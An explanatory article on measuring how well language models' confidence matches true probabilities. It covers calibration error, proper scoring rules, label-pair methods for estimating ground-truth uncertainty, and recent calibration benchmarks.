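# Datasets with ground-truth uncertainty for evaluating language model calibration

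## What calibration means and what a true probability would add

A dataset with ground-truth uncertainty records, for each test item, the true probability of every possible answer, or a close estimate of it. Most test sets record only one answer per item, called the label. Researchers want the probabilities so that they can check the ones that language models (programs trained on large bodies of text to predict what comes next) attach to their answers. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that a borrower will default on a loan. The label records only whether that borrower defaulted, which isn't enough to judge the estimate. If researchers knew that the true probability was, say, 45%, they could tell that the model's estimate was 25 percentage points too high.

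The true probability, written p*(x), is the probability of each outcome given exactly the information shown in the input x.

People and other software act on a model's confidence, so errors in it have consequences. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable. If one model's confidence drops on the questions it gets wrong, its users know which answers to double-check. The researchers reviewed the public technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every report listed results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration figure.

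### Reading a confidence from a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which for an answer of T tokens is the product raised to the power 1/T. In another variant, researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compute P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) from the next-token probabilities.

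One can also prompt the model to give a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer, as its stated confidence.

Another method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the generation, and count how often the answers agree in meaning. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, drew 16 answers per question. If 12 of the 16 name Canberra, the confidence in Canberra is 0.75. This share describes how the model generates text, and it equals the model's degree of belief only if the model produces each answer in proportion to its belief in that answer. Matta and colleagues call this assumption sampling faithfulness. A model could in principle be 50% confident in an answer and still produce it every time.

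These methods give different numbers for the same model, and small changes within one method can also affect the result. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text placed before each answer when measuring its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether the token score or the confidence the model stated looked better calibrated.

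A model's stated confidence also varies with how it is elicited. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost two points. The rank correlations between formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25, far below the 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for a stable quantity. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in about a quarter of those cases the same model passed when given the option. Any calibration figure therefore applies to a model and the particular method used to measure its confidence.

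### Calibration and its usual measure

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases given 70%, about 70% come true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the correct one and P̂ is the model's confidence. A finite test set rarely contains many answers with exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compare averages within each bin. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

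ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

n is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers have confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, averaging 0.85, and 150 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10, so the bin adds 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the total.

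A predictor can reach a low ECE without knowing anything about individual cases. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who announces 50% every evening is calibrated, and so is one with a crystal ball who announces 0% or 100% and is always right. Similarly, Matta and colleagues note that a language model has a calibration error of exactly zero if it always outputs its overall accuracy as its confidence. They add that calibration is always relative to some set of questions, so a model with a good score on a whole benchmark can be badly calibrated on one topic within it.

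### Proper scoring rules and the split of log loss

Other scores do penalise the forecaster who always announces 50%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Log loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.7 has a log loss of 0.36 nats if the event occurs and 1.20 nats if it does not. Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

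For log loss, a short calculation shows how the true probability enters. Take a yes-or-no case with true probability p and prediction q. The expected log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Adding and subtracting the same terms in p gives two parts:

[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] + [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first bracket is the entropy of the true probability. It does not contain q, so no predictor can lower it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one. It is the extra log loss that a predictor incurs on average by using its own probabilities instead of the true ones, and it is zero only when q = p. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average KL divergence over test items as its main measure, because a model could still avoid this part of the log loss. The Brier score splits in the same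 way, into p(1 − p) and (p − q)².

The two brackets correspond to the old distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for a predictor who knows p*(x). Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more learning can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone might give 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word.

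Not all researchers define epistemic uncertainty as KL divergence. *Position* (2025), a position paper on language-model agents, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, each of which predicts a different outcome with certainty. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is high if it is defined as disagreement between candidate models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many candidate models remain. The advantage of KL divergence is that one can compute it for a single item and a single model, provided p* is known.

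Knowing p* also lets us calculate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any predictor can reach with the information shown. For a yes-or-no outcome, the best guess is the more likely answer, which is wrong with probability min(p*, 1 − p*). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all inputs. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) explains that this calculation requires only the true probabilities, not a classifier.

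### A worked example with two kinds of loan

In a set of loans, half have a true default probability of 0.1 and half have 0.5. The application form shows which group each loan belongs to. Overall, 30% of the loans default.

The first predictor outputs 0.3 for every loan. Since 30% of the loans default, it is perfectly calibrated. Its KL divergence on the safer loans is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.116 nats. On the riskier ones it is about 0.087, and the mean is about 0.10. A second predictor outputs the true values, 0.1 and 0.5. It is also perfectly calibrated, and its KL divergence is zero. A third predictor outputs 0.2 for the safer loans and 0.4 for the riskier ones, which are both too close to the average of 0.3.

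| Output for safer / riskier loans | ECE | Error rate | Brier score | Log loss (nats) | Mean KL from truth (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.3 | 0 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.10 | 30% | 0.18 | 0.538 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 / 0.5 | 0 | 30% | 0.17 | 0.509 | 0 |

ECE does not distinguish the constant predictor from the true one, and it ranks the timid predictor last even though its probabilities are much closer to the truth than the constant 0.3. Accuracy does not distinguish the three predictors either, because they all have the same error rate, which is also the Bayes error. But a lender who accepts loans with a default risk below 20% would reject every applicant using the constant predictor and lend to half of them using the true one.

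Brier score and log loss rank the three correctly, and in a large enough sample they would do so from recorded labels alone. But the labels don't show the lowest achievable loss, so a researcher who measures a log loss of 0.538 cannot tell whether nearly all of it is unavoidable, as it is here, or whether a better predictor could reduce it to 0.2.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits the avoidable part in two. The first piece is miscalibration, the gap between an output and the frequency of the event among cases with that output. The second, which *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls grouping loss, is the information lost when the predictor gives the same output to cases with different true probabilities. The timid predictor's 0.029 nats are all miscalibration, and relabelling 0.2 as 0.1 and 0.4 as 0.5 removes them. The constant predictor's 0.102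 nats are all grouping loss, which relabelling can't reduce because every loan gets the same output.

Calibrated outputs can also mislead anyone who treats them as true probabilities. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe two equally common inputs with true probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a predictor that always outputs 0.5. That predictor is calibrated, but an analyst who computed the Bayes error from its outputs would get 50% instead of the correct 10%. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, warn more generally that even perfectly calibrated soft labels (labels given as probabilities) can lead to a substantially wrong estimate of the Bayes error.

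Ghosh and colleagues measured something close to the constant predictor. On 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). After recalibration, stated confidence stayed near the overall success rate and hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This result depends a good deal on recalibration. Matta and colleagues scored raw confidences from a different model on short factual questions, where stated confidence was close to certainty whether or not the answer was right. Agreement among samples had the lowest calibration error there, at 0.25 against 0.70 or more for the other two methods they tried.

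### Three quantities under one name

Researchers use "ground-truth uncertainty" and similar terms for at least three different quantities, and a result about one does not necessarily hold for the others.

The loan example concerns the frequency of an outcome given the visible information, which is p*(x) in the strict sense. One would find it by counting defaults among all loans whose forms look the same. Population records, resolved events and simulated tasks all provide evidence about this frequency. Answer frequencies in text do too, if we treat what a writer wrote as the outcome.

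The distribution of human judgments is a different quantity. If 60 of 100 people call a remark offensive, the human label distribution is 60–40. No later event will settle whether the remark was offensive, and a different group of people might split differently. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) defines the corresponding test, which is that for each individual input, the model's probability for a label should equal the share of people who would choose it. Data from many annotators help estimate that share.

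Another quantity is a model's own chance of answering correctly. *Blind Spots* (2026) measures this directly on command-line computing tasks. Before each task, the researchers asked the model five times for its probability of success and took the mean. They then had the model attempt the task repeatedly and compared that mean with its actual success rate. This rate is specific to the model, so a stronger model will have a different rate on the same task. Benchmarks that score confidence against right and wrong answers and training with right-or-wrong labels both concern this quantity. Training on known distributions can instead target outcome frequencies or human judgments, depending on where the target probabilities come from.

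The three can differ widely on the *kichwa* question. The word has one meaning, so the outcome probability for "head" is either 0 or 1. A poll of people who speak no Swahili might split about 50–50. A model that has learned the word wrongly could have a success rate of zero over any number of attempts.

The usual definition of calibration obscures these differences. Baan and colleagues quote a typical explanation, that an event given a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time, and observe that "event" can mean either that a label occurs for this input or that the model's answer is correct. They raise the case of a model that spreads its probability evenly over all answers. This could mean that every answer is reasonable or that the model should not be trusted on this question, and a single distribution cannot express both.

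### The true probability depends on what is shown

Suppose the bank removes the line on the application form that separates safer loans from riskier ones. The loans and the constant predictor stay the same, but p*(x) is now 0.3 for every form, so the constant predictor is exactly right. Its 0.102 nats of avoidable loss become unavoidable, and the entropy rises from 0.509 to 0.611 nats. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude more generally that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not absolute, and that one can turn into the other when the description of the cases changes.

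Extra facts lower aleatoric uncertainty on average, but not in every case. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of an apartment that has almost no chance of selling, based on its listed features. Learning that it is a Park Avenue penthouse may move the probability towards 0.5, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Similarly, restoring the deleted line moves the probability for the riskier loans from 0.3 to 0.5.

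This dependence raises an old objection to the idea of true probabilities. Dawid asks how likely a man called Sam is to die within twelve months. One can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, or among those who also share his smoking habits, diet and level of exercise. Each choice gives a different figure, and adding characteristics shrinks the group until only Sam is left. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) argues that data can be used to estimate average outcomes over large enough groups, but never one individual's probability. Dawid himself thinks that objective individual risks do not exist.

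The definition of p*(x) does not need them to exist, because the input x selects the reference class, which is all the cases that would look the same on the page. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) takes a similar view. It cites the argument that probabilities are always conditional on some description of the event, and denies that the reference class problem is a problem at all. Dawid's mathematics also supports treating probabilities as relative to the visible information. His test requires a forecaster to be calibrated on every subset of cases that this information can pick out, such as all Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. Two forecasters who both pass must agree more and more closely in the long run, so the visible information and the outcomes almost determine the right probabilities. The constant forecast of 0.3 passes the ordinary calibration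 test but fails Dawid's once someone checks the safer loans separately.

A probability stored in a test set is correct only for the exact text that goes with it. If an editor adds a sentence saying that the borrower missed two payments last year, the old value no longer applies. Information from outside the text causes the same problem. If a language model's training data covered a named borrower's bankruptcy, the model can rightly give a probability far from p*(x), and comparing it with the stored value would count the better forecast as an error.

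## What one recorded answer per question can reveal

In the loan example, the recorded labels couldn't show how much of a model's loss was avoidable. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives two possible reasons for a high loss: the outcomes may be random, or they may follow a deterministic rule too complex for the predictor to learn.

### Two worlds with the same data

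Suppose we have a very large collection of yes-or-no questions, no two alike. In world A, a new toss of a fair coin decides the label each time someone records one, so p*(x) is 0.5 for every question. In world B, a hidden rule fixes the answer to every question, so p*(x) is always 0 or 1. One coin toss per question set this rule before anyone collected data.

A researcher who records one label for each of 1,000 questions gets 1,000 independent coin tosses in either world. The two datasets follow the same probability distribution, so no statistic can distinguish them. More questions don't help if each one is new.

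A model that always outputs 0.5 has a log loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats, in both worlds. Its KL divergence from the truth is 0 in world A, where all of this loss is entropy, and 0.693 nats in world B, where the entropy is 0. Any estimate of the KL divergence computed from single labels has the same distribution in both worlds, so its average error must be at least half the difference, about 0.35 nats, in at least one of them, even with a million questions.

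Calibration tests have the same limit. Gopalan and Hu describe calibration as a form of indistinguishability. They pair each forecast first with the real label, then with an artificial label drawn at random using the forecast as its probability. The predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the two sets have the same distribution, and the constant 0.5 meets this condition in both worlds. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) extends the idea to families of algorithms for distinguishing real outcomes from artificial ones. These algorithms may have access to the individual case and even the predictor, but they still receive sampled outcomes rather than p*.

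Some models, such as ensembles of networks that each give their own probability, report a distribution over probabilities instead of a single one. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test of such reports that needs only one label per input. Among inputs with the same reported distribution, the share of positive labels should equal the distribution's mean. Suppose half the labels are positive, either because every question has a true probability of 0.5 or because half the questions have a probability of 0 and half have a probability of 1. In both cases, a model passes if it reports "certainly 0.5" for every question or "either 0 or 1, equally likely" for every question. The test can't show which report is right about the individual questions, because it averages over all inputs with the same report.

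### Confidence intervals without assumptions

World B is an extreme case, and one might hope that with enough data a researcher could at least put a narrow interval around p* in more ordinary situations. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that this is impossible under the following conditions:

- The data are n independent examples from one distribution, each with a single yes-or-no label.
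- The interval for a new input must contain p* with a probability of at least, say, 95%, whatever the distribution is. This is an average over new inputs, so the interval may fail for particular ones.
- No single input has a positive probability of occurring, so inputs never repeat.

Barber shows that any procedure that meets the coverage requirement must also cover the new label itself, which is 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. As in the two-worlds argument, the data can't rule out a hidden rule under which p* equals the label, so the interval has to allow for one. However large n is, the expected width of a 95% interval is at least 0.95, out of a possible 1, if p* is 0.5 everywhere, and at least 0.75 if p* is 0.1 everywhere.

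A researcher can avoid this result by also assuming that p* changes smoothly from one input to the next. The labels of neighbouring inputs can then substitute for repeated labels of the same input. The interval is only as reliable as this assumption, which is hard to defend for text because inserting the word "not" can reverse an answer.

Valid intervals can also become narrow when inputs repeat. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that when there are only finitely many possible inputs, valid intervals shrink towards zero width as data accumulate, because each input eventually gets many labels. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) covers the cases between this and inputs that never repeat. With n observations and effectively M different inputs, intervals can shrink when M is much smaller than n² but can't when M is much larger. The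 smallest achievable width is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

The n² threshold comes from how often a sample repeats an input. A sample of n draws from M equally likely inputs contains about n²/(2M) matching pairs. With 10,000 examples and a million possible inputs, that is about 50 pairs, even though the sample misses about 99% of the inputs. When M is far above n², as it usually is for test questions written in free text, a sample almost never contains the same input twice.

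### What a second label adds

Suppose the researcher records two independent labels for each question. The two labels disagree half the time in world A and never in world B. In world A, the chance of seeing no disagreement in ten pairs is 1 in 1,024, so a handful of questions is enough to distinguish the two worlds, which a million single labels could not do.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives a medical example. For each X-ray in a group, a model predicts a 50% chance that the broken bone needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half show a bone that clearly needs a cast and half show one that clearly does not. Independent opinions from two doctors on each scan would distinguish these cases.

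In general, two labels for the same input disagree if the first is positive and the second negative, or the other way round. Each of these has probability p*(1 − p*), so averaging over inputs gives

P(Y₁ ≠ Y₂) = 2 E[p*(1 − p*)].

p*(1 − p*) is also the part of the Brier score that no predictor can avoid. Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the unavoidable Brier loss, and subtracting it from a model's Brier score leaves the avoidable part, the average of (p* − q)². In the earlier loan example, half the loans had a default probability of 0.1 and half 0.5, so two labels for the same form would disagree 34% of the time, and the unavoidable loss is 0.17. The constant forecast of 0.3 had a Brier score of 0.21, so 0.04 of its score was avoidable. The researcher can calculate this without knowing p* for any loan.

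The second label must be drawn independently, given the same visible information. For the loans, this means using a different borrower with an identical form. Looking up the same borrower's record again would return the same outcome every time and make any dataset resemble world B. A second annotator who has seen the first one's answer causes a milder form of the same error. Ahdritz and colleagues note that independent labels are available when several experts can judge the same item, or when a large model supplies the labels for training a small one. A patient's health outcome, however, happens only once.

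### Predicting pairs of labels

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of labels to train a model that estimates its own error. The model predicts the first label from the input, then the second from the input and the first label, which the researchers compare to a student peeking at someone else's answer. If the model's probability already equals the true probability p*(x), seeing the first label gives it no reason to change its forecast for the second. If the model gives the same output to questions with different true probabilities, the first label helps show which kind of question it is, and a calibrated model will shift its forecast towards that label.

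The size of the shift gives a variance:

V(y | x) = p̂(y | x) × [p̂(y | y, x) − p̂(y | x)]

Here p̂(y | x) is the model's probability for answer y, and p̂(y | y, x) is its probability for y after seeing y as the first label. In world A, the variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. In world B, a model can learn from training pairs that the two labels always match, even if it never learns the rule. The variance is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, the squared distance from 0.5 to a true probability of 0 or 1.

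Johnson and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the model is calibrated at predicting pairs, then V is the average squared gap between its probability and p* among the inputs that it treats alike. They call this property second-order calibration. At most a share β of those inputs can have a gap of √(V/β) or more. With V = 0.0005 and β = 0.05, at least 95% of the true probabilities lie within 0.1 of the model's output. The guarantee covers groups of inputs, so a particular question may be among the other 5%.

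A model that is not calibrated on pairs can still get valid intervals for yes-or-no labels. The researcher needs a separate set of label pairs and computes (Y₁ − q)(Y₂ − q) for each one, where q is the model's probability. Because the labels are independent given the input, the expected value of this product is (p* − q)². Comparing the products with the model's variance estimates gives a factor for widening or narrowing its intervals. This requires no assumption about p*, and Barber's limit doesn't apply because each input has two labels. The researchers' illustration used a million pairs for this step.

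Researchers tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. An image model trained on pairs estimated an average variance of 0.054, summed over the ten possible labels, and its actual squared error was 0.052. A conventional ensemble of eight networks estimated 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053. When the researchers added classes and scrambled part of each image, the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 although its error nearly tripled. The pair-trained model's estimate rose to 0.153, close to its actual error of 0.150.

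The evidence for text comes from an artificial task, in which Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about a requested digit of π, such as whether it is even or how it is spelled. They then divided the model's probability for each statement it generated by its probability for the same statement when that statement was already in the context. For a calibrated model, one minus this ratio is an upper limit on the rate of false statements. The actual rate was usually below the limit. But some ratios exceeded 1, which can't happen if the model is calibrated, and a few malformed outputs had ratios around 10,000. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of making calibrated predictions over all possible pairs of texts. The theorem's main condition therefore held only approximately, even in this simple setting.

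### Recovering the spread of true probabilities

Ahdritz and colleagues aim to recover the full distribution of p*, not just its variance, within each group of inputs that receive the same prediction. For instance, a predictor might report that half the questions in a group have a true probability of 0.2 and half have 0.8. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if the mix it reports matches the actual mix in every group. Its reported aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average true entropy in the group, and the rest of its uncertainty equals the average KL divergence from the individual p* values to the group's mean.

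Researchers can approximate this with k-snapshots, which are sets of k independent labels for the same input. For yes-or-no labels, a snapshot reduces to the share of positives. Researchers group inputs by the model's prediction, collect snapshots in each group, and use the observed distribution of shares as the new prediction. With k = 1, this is ordinary recalibration.

With k labels per input, one can determine the group averages of p*, p*² and so on up to the k-th power. The unavoidable Brier loss involves only p* and p*², so two labels per input are enough to determine its group average.

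Estimating average entropy takes more labels per question. Suppose half the questions in one collection have a true probability of 0.25 and half have 0.75. In another collection, three quarters have 0.5, one eighth have 0 and one eighth have 1. Pairs of labels disagree 37.5% of the time in both collections, and sets of three labels also have the same distribution in both, but the average entropy is 0.562 nats in the first and 0.520 in the second. The labels differ in distribution only when there are at least four per question. All four agree for 32.0% of questions in the first collection and 34.4% in the second. To estimate entropy with an error of at most ε, the proof by Ahdritz and colleagues uses a number of labels per input that grows like (1/ε)^1.39, so a tenfold smaller error takes about 24 times as many labels.

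Using snapshots of k yes-or-no labels to estimate the full distribution of p* adds an error of at most 1/(2√k) in probability, or 0.05 with 100 labels. The researcher also needs enough inputs in every group. By the paper's bound, about 1,000 inputs with two labels each are enough for an error of 0.1 on its distance measure, with 95% confidence. With ten possible answers, the figure rises to about 8,200 inputs, and with five labels per input instead of two, it reaches about 278,000. These are worst-case guarantees and smaller samples may work well in practice, but the paper lists this growth in sample size as a limitation.

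Estimating only the average second-order error takes less data. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) estimate it from n label pairs with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and prove that no method can do much better. Their result applies to a predictor with a small amount of random noise deliberately added to its outputs. Without this or some other restriction, the worst-case estimation error need not shrink at all as n grows.

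One experiment used 20,000 simulated pairs to correct an ensemble of 20 badly undertrained networks. The correlation between the ensemble's reported variance and the true variance rose from 0.10 to 0.74. The researchers also applied the method to crowd workers' judgments of the sentiment in weather-related messages, with 20 votes per message, to find messages on which two new workers would disagree. Among the 5% of messages that the corrected model ranked highest, 46.4% produced a disagreement. Correcting only the mean prediction gave 30.9%, and perfect knowledge would have given 49.8%. The researchers constructed the model's scores for this test to make simpler corrections fail, so the result shows that the information in pairs can matter, but not how often it does.

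### How many labels fix one probability

All of these methods describe averages over groups. To know p* for one question, a researcher has to label it many times. With k independent labels, the share of positives has a standard error of √(p*(1 − p*)/k), which is largest at p* = 0.5.

| Labels per question | Standard error at p* = 0.5 | Apparent KL of a perfect forecast (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.116 |
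| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The last column gives the average KL divergence that a forecast of exactly 0.5 would appear to have if the researcher treated the observed share as the truth. With five labels, this error alone is larger than the constant forecast's error of 0.102 nats in the loan example. With 100 labels, it is small enough for the researcher to detect a forecast that far off, but two good models would still be hard to tell apart.

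A fixed budget of 10,000 labels can cover 5,000 questions twice, 100 questions 100 times or 4 questions 2,500 times. In world A, the 5,000 pairs would measure the avoidable Brier loss of the constant 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.0035, but we would learn almost nothing about any one question. Labelling 100 questions 100 times each gives usable probabilities for individual questions but a much narrower sample of the subject. Ahdritz and colleagues list this trade-off between more labels and more inputs as an open problem. The choice also depends on the price per label, which differs a great deal between kinds of annotation.

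### What single labels do measure

One label per question is enough to check average frequencies, and for some decisions that is all a user needs. Gopalan and Hu describe someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. If they know the true probability of rain, the best policy is to carry the umbrella whenever it is at least 0.1. The same threshold is best for someone who has only a calibrated forecast, even if the forecast is far from the true probability on particular days. One label per question is also enough for Dawid's checks on subgroups if each subgroup is large enough.

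Single recorded answers can set an upper limit on aleatoric uncertainty. A model's expected log loss is the average entropy of the answers plus a KL divergence, which can't be negative. So if a model has a log loss of 0.538 nats on a large set of new questions, the average entropy is at most about 0.538 nats. If another model reaches 0.2, the limit falls to about 0.2. There is no lower limit when questions never repeat, because a rule that determines every answer, but that nobody has found yet, would fit the same data.

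Single labels are most useful for comparing models. Two models tested on the same questions face the same entropy, so it cancels when one subtracts their losses:

(log loss of model 1) − (log loss of model 2) = (KL of model 1) − (KL of model 2)

The difference between two models' expected log losses exactly equals the difference between their KL divergences from the true probabilities. The observed difference in log loss estimates this quantity, so ordinary labels can show how much closer to the truth one model is than the other. In the loan example, the constant and timid forecasts had log losses of 0.611 and 0.538, and KL divergences of 0.102 and 0.029. Both differences are 0.073 nats. The same subtraction works for the Brier score.

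The cost is sample size. Suppose p* is 0.7 for every question, one model forecasts 0.7 and another forecasts 0.6. When the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the correct forecast is ahead by 0.07. When it does not happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the correct forecast is behind by 0.13. The average advantage is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01,

with a standard deviation of 0.092 per question. For the expected advantage to equal two standard errors, n must satisfy 0.01 = 2 × 0.092/√n, which gives about 340 questions. Even then, chance would keep the observed gap below two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level takes about 660.

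The number of questions required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the forecasts. If the worse model forecasts 0.68 instead of 0.6, a gap of two standard errors in the scores requires 8,400 questions, and at 0.69 it requires about 34,000. Using log loss doesn't reduce the requirement, which is about 350 questions for the original pair of forecasts.

A researcher who knows p* needs no labels for this comparison. The squared errors on each question are (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0 and (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, so a single question gives the exact difference. Averaging over questions requires no sampled labels either, as Dai and colleagues point out for the KL divergence. If p* varies from question to question, the only sampling error left comes from the choice of questions.

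## Benchmarks that score confidence against right and wrong answers

Language-model benchmarks rarely have repeated labels for the same question, but most have an answer key. Researchers can use it to grade each answer as right (1) or wrong (0), then compare the grades with the model's confidence. This tests the model's estimate of its own chance of being right, which can differ from the probability of an outcome or the share of people who would choose an answer.

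### From a question to a score

The usual evaluation has four steps:

1. Researchers ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They compare the answer with a single reference answer and grade it 1 or 0.
3. They obtain a confidence from token probabilities, a stated number or agreement among repeated answers.
4. They compute ECE, the Brier score or AUROC from the pairs of confidences and grades.

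AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model's confidences on five questions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the first, second and fourth answers are right. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in four, the same in one and the lower in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Halving all five confidences would change the calibration but not the AUROC. A model that gives the same confidence every time has an AUROC of 0.5.

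This kind of evaluation takes little work because the answer key already exists. It also helps people decide whether to act on a model's answer, because it directly measures how often answers with that confidence are right, at least for the kind of question in the benchmark.

### Results from short and long answers

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, each with one accepted answer. Matta and colleagues used 1,500 of them to test Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. Agreement among 16 sampled answers picked out the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.596 for the true-or-false method and 0.559 for stated confidence, which was only slightly better than chance. Agreement was also the best calibrated, as measured by a variant of ECE that squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the root, so large gaps count for more.

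*UBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 11,978 questions from 24 existing datasets. Each question comes with a proposed answer, which may be right or wrong, and the model chooses one of ten confidence ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%. The midpoint of the range counts as the model's confidence. Among 20 models, ECE ranged from 13.0% for Qwen2.5-72B to 36.8% for Qwen2-7B, with GPT-4o at 13.6%.

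These models are now old, but the study also shows how much the question format matters. On one dataset, the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B was 23% with ten ranges, 30% with five and 31% with twenty. It may also matter that the proposed answers come from the researchers and not from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own output than when the same answer comes from the user. A UBench score may therefore not apply to a model's confidence in its own answers.

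The largest recent test of longer answers comes from Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models on seven datasets of science and arithmetic questions. The models reasoned at length, but each response ended in a result that could be right or wrong, such as a number or a verdict on one multiple-choice option. The researchers took 250 questions per dataset, drew ten responses per prompt and compared four confidence measures:

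- **Answer frequency**, the share of the responses that gave the same answer, was the only measure with good calibration.
- **Stated confidence** clustered on a few high values and had no meaningful relation to correctness in ordinary chat models. It was somewhat better in some reasoning models, especially OpenAI's open gpt-oss family.
- **The true-or-false method** gave values near 1 for most answers in several models, whether or not the answers were right.
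- **Claim-conditioned probability**, which multiplies a confidence for each token, fell towards zero as responses got longer.

Müller and colleagues also warn against relying on ECE alone, because it depends heavily on accuracy when a model's confidences are all similar. A model that gives 97% to every answer has an ECE of 0.02 on a test where it is right 95% of the time, and 0.47 on a test where it is right half the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 on both, so the low ECE on the easy test doesn't mean that the model can recognise its errors. In one pair of results from the study, the method with the lower ECE gave scores with no meaningful relation to correctness, while the other method's scores clearly tracked it.

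### What developers report

Model developers publish few such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none for nine model families, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. They describe their review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. They name one earlier exception, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before training on human feedback and much less well calibrated afterwards. Müller and colleagues found the same decline in open models, though its size varied.

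Most benchmarks in the nine reports consist of multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics or coding questions, which developers already grade as right or wrong. To measure calibration, they would only need to record a confidence for each answer, so the extra work doesn't explain the omission. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame convention and propose a calibration column on every leaderboard.

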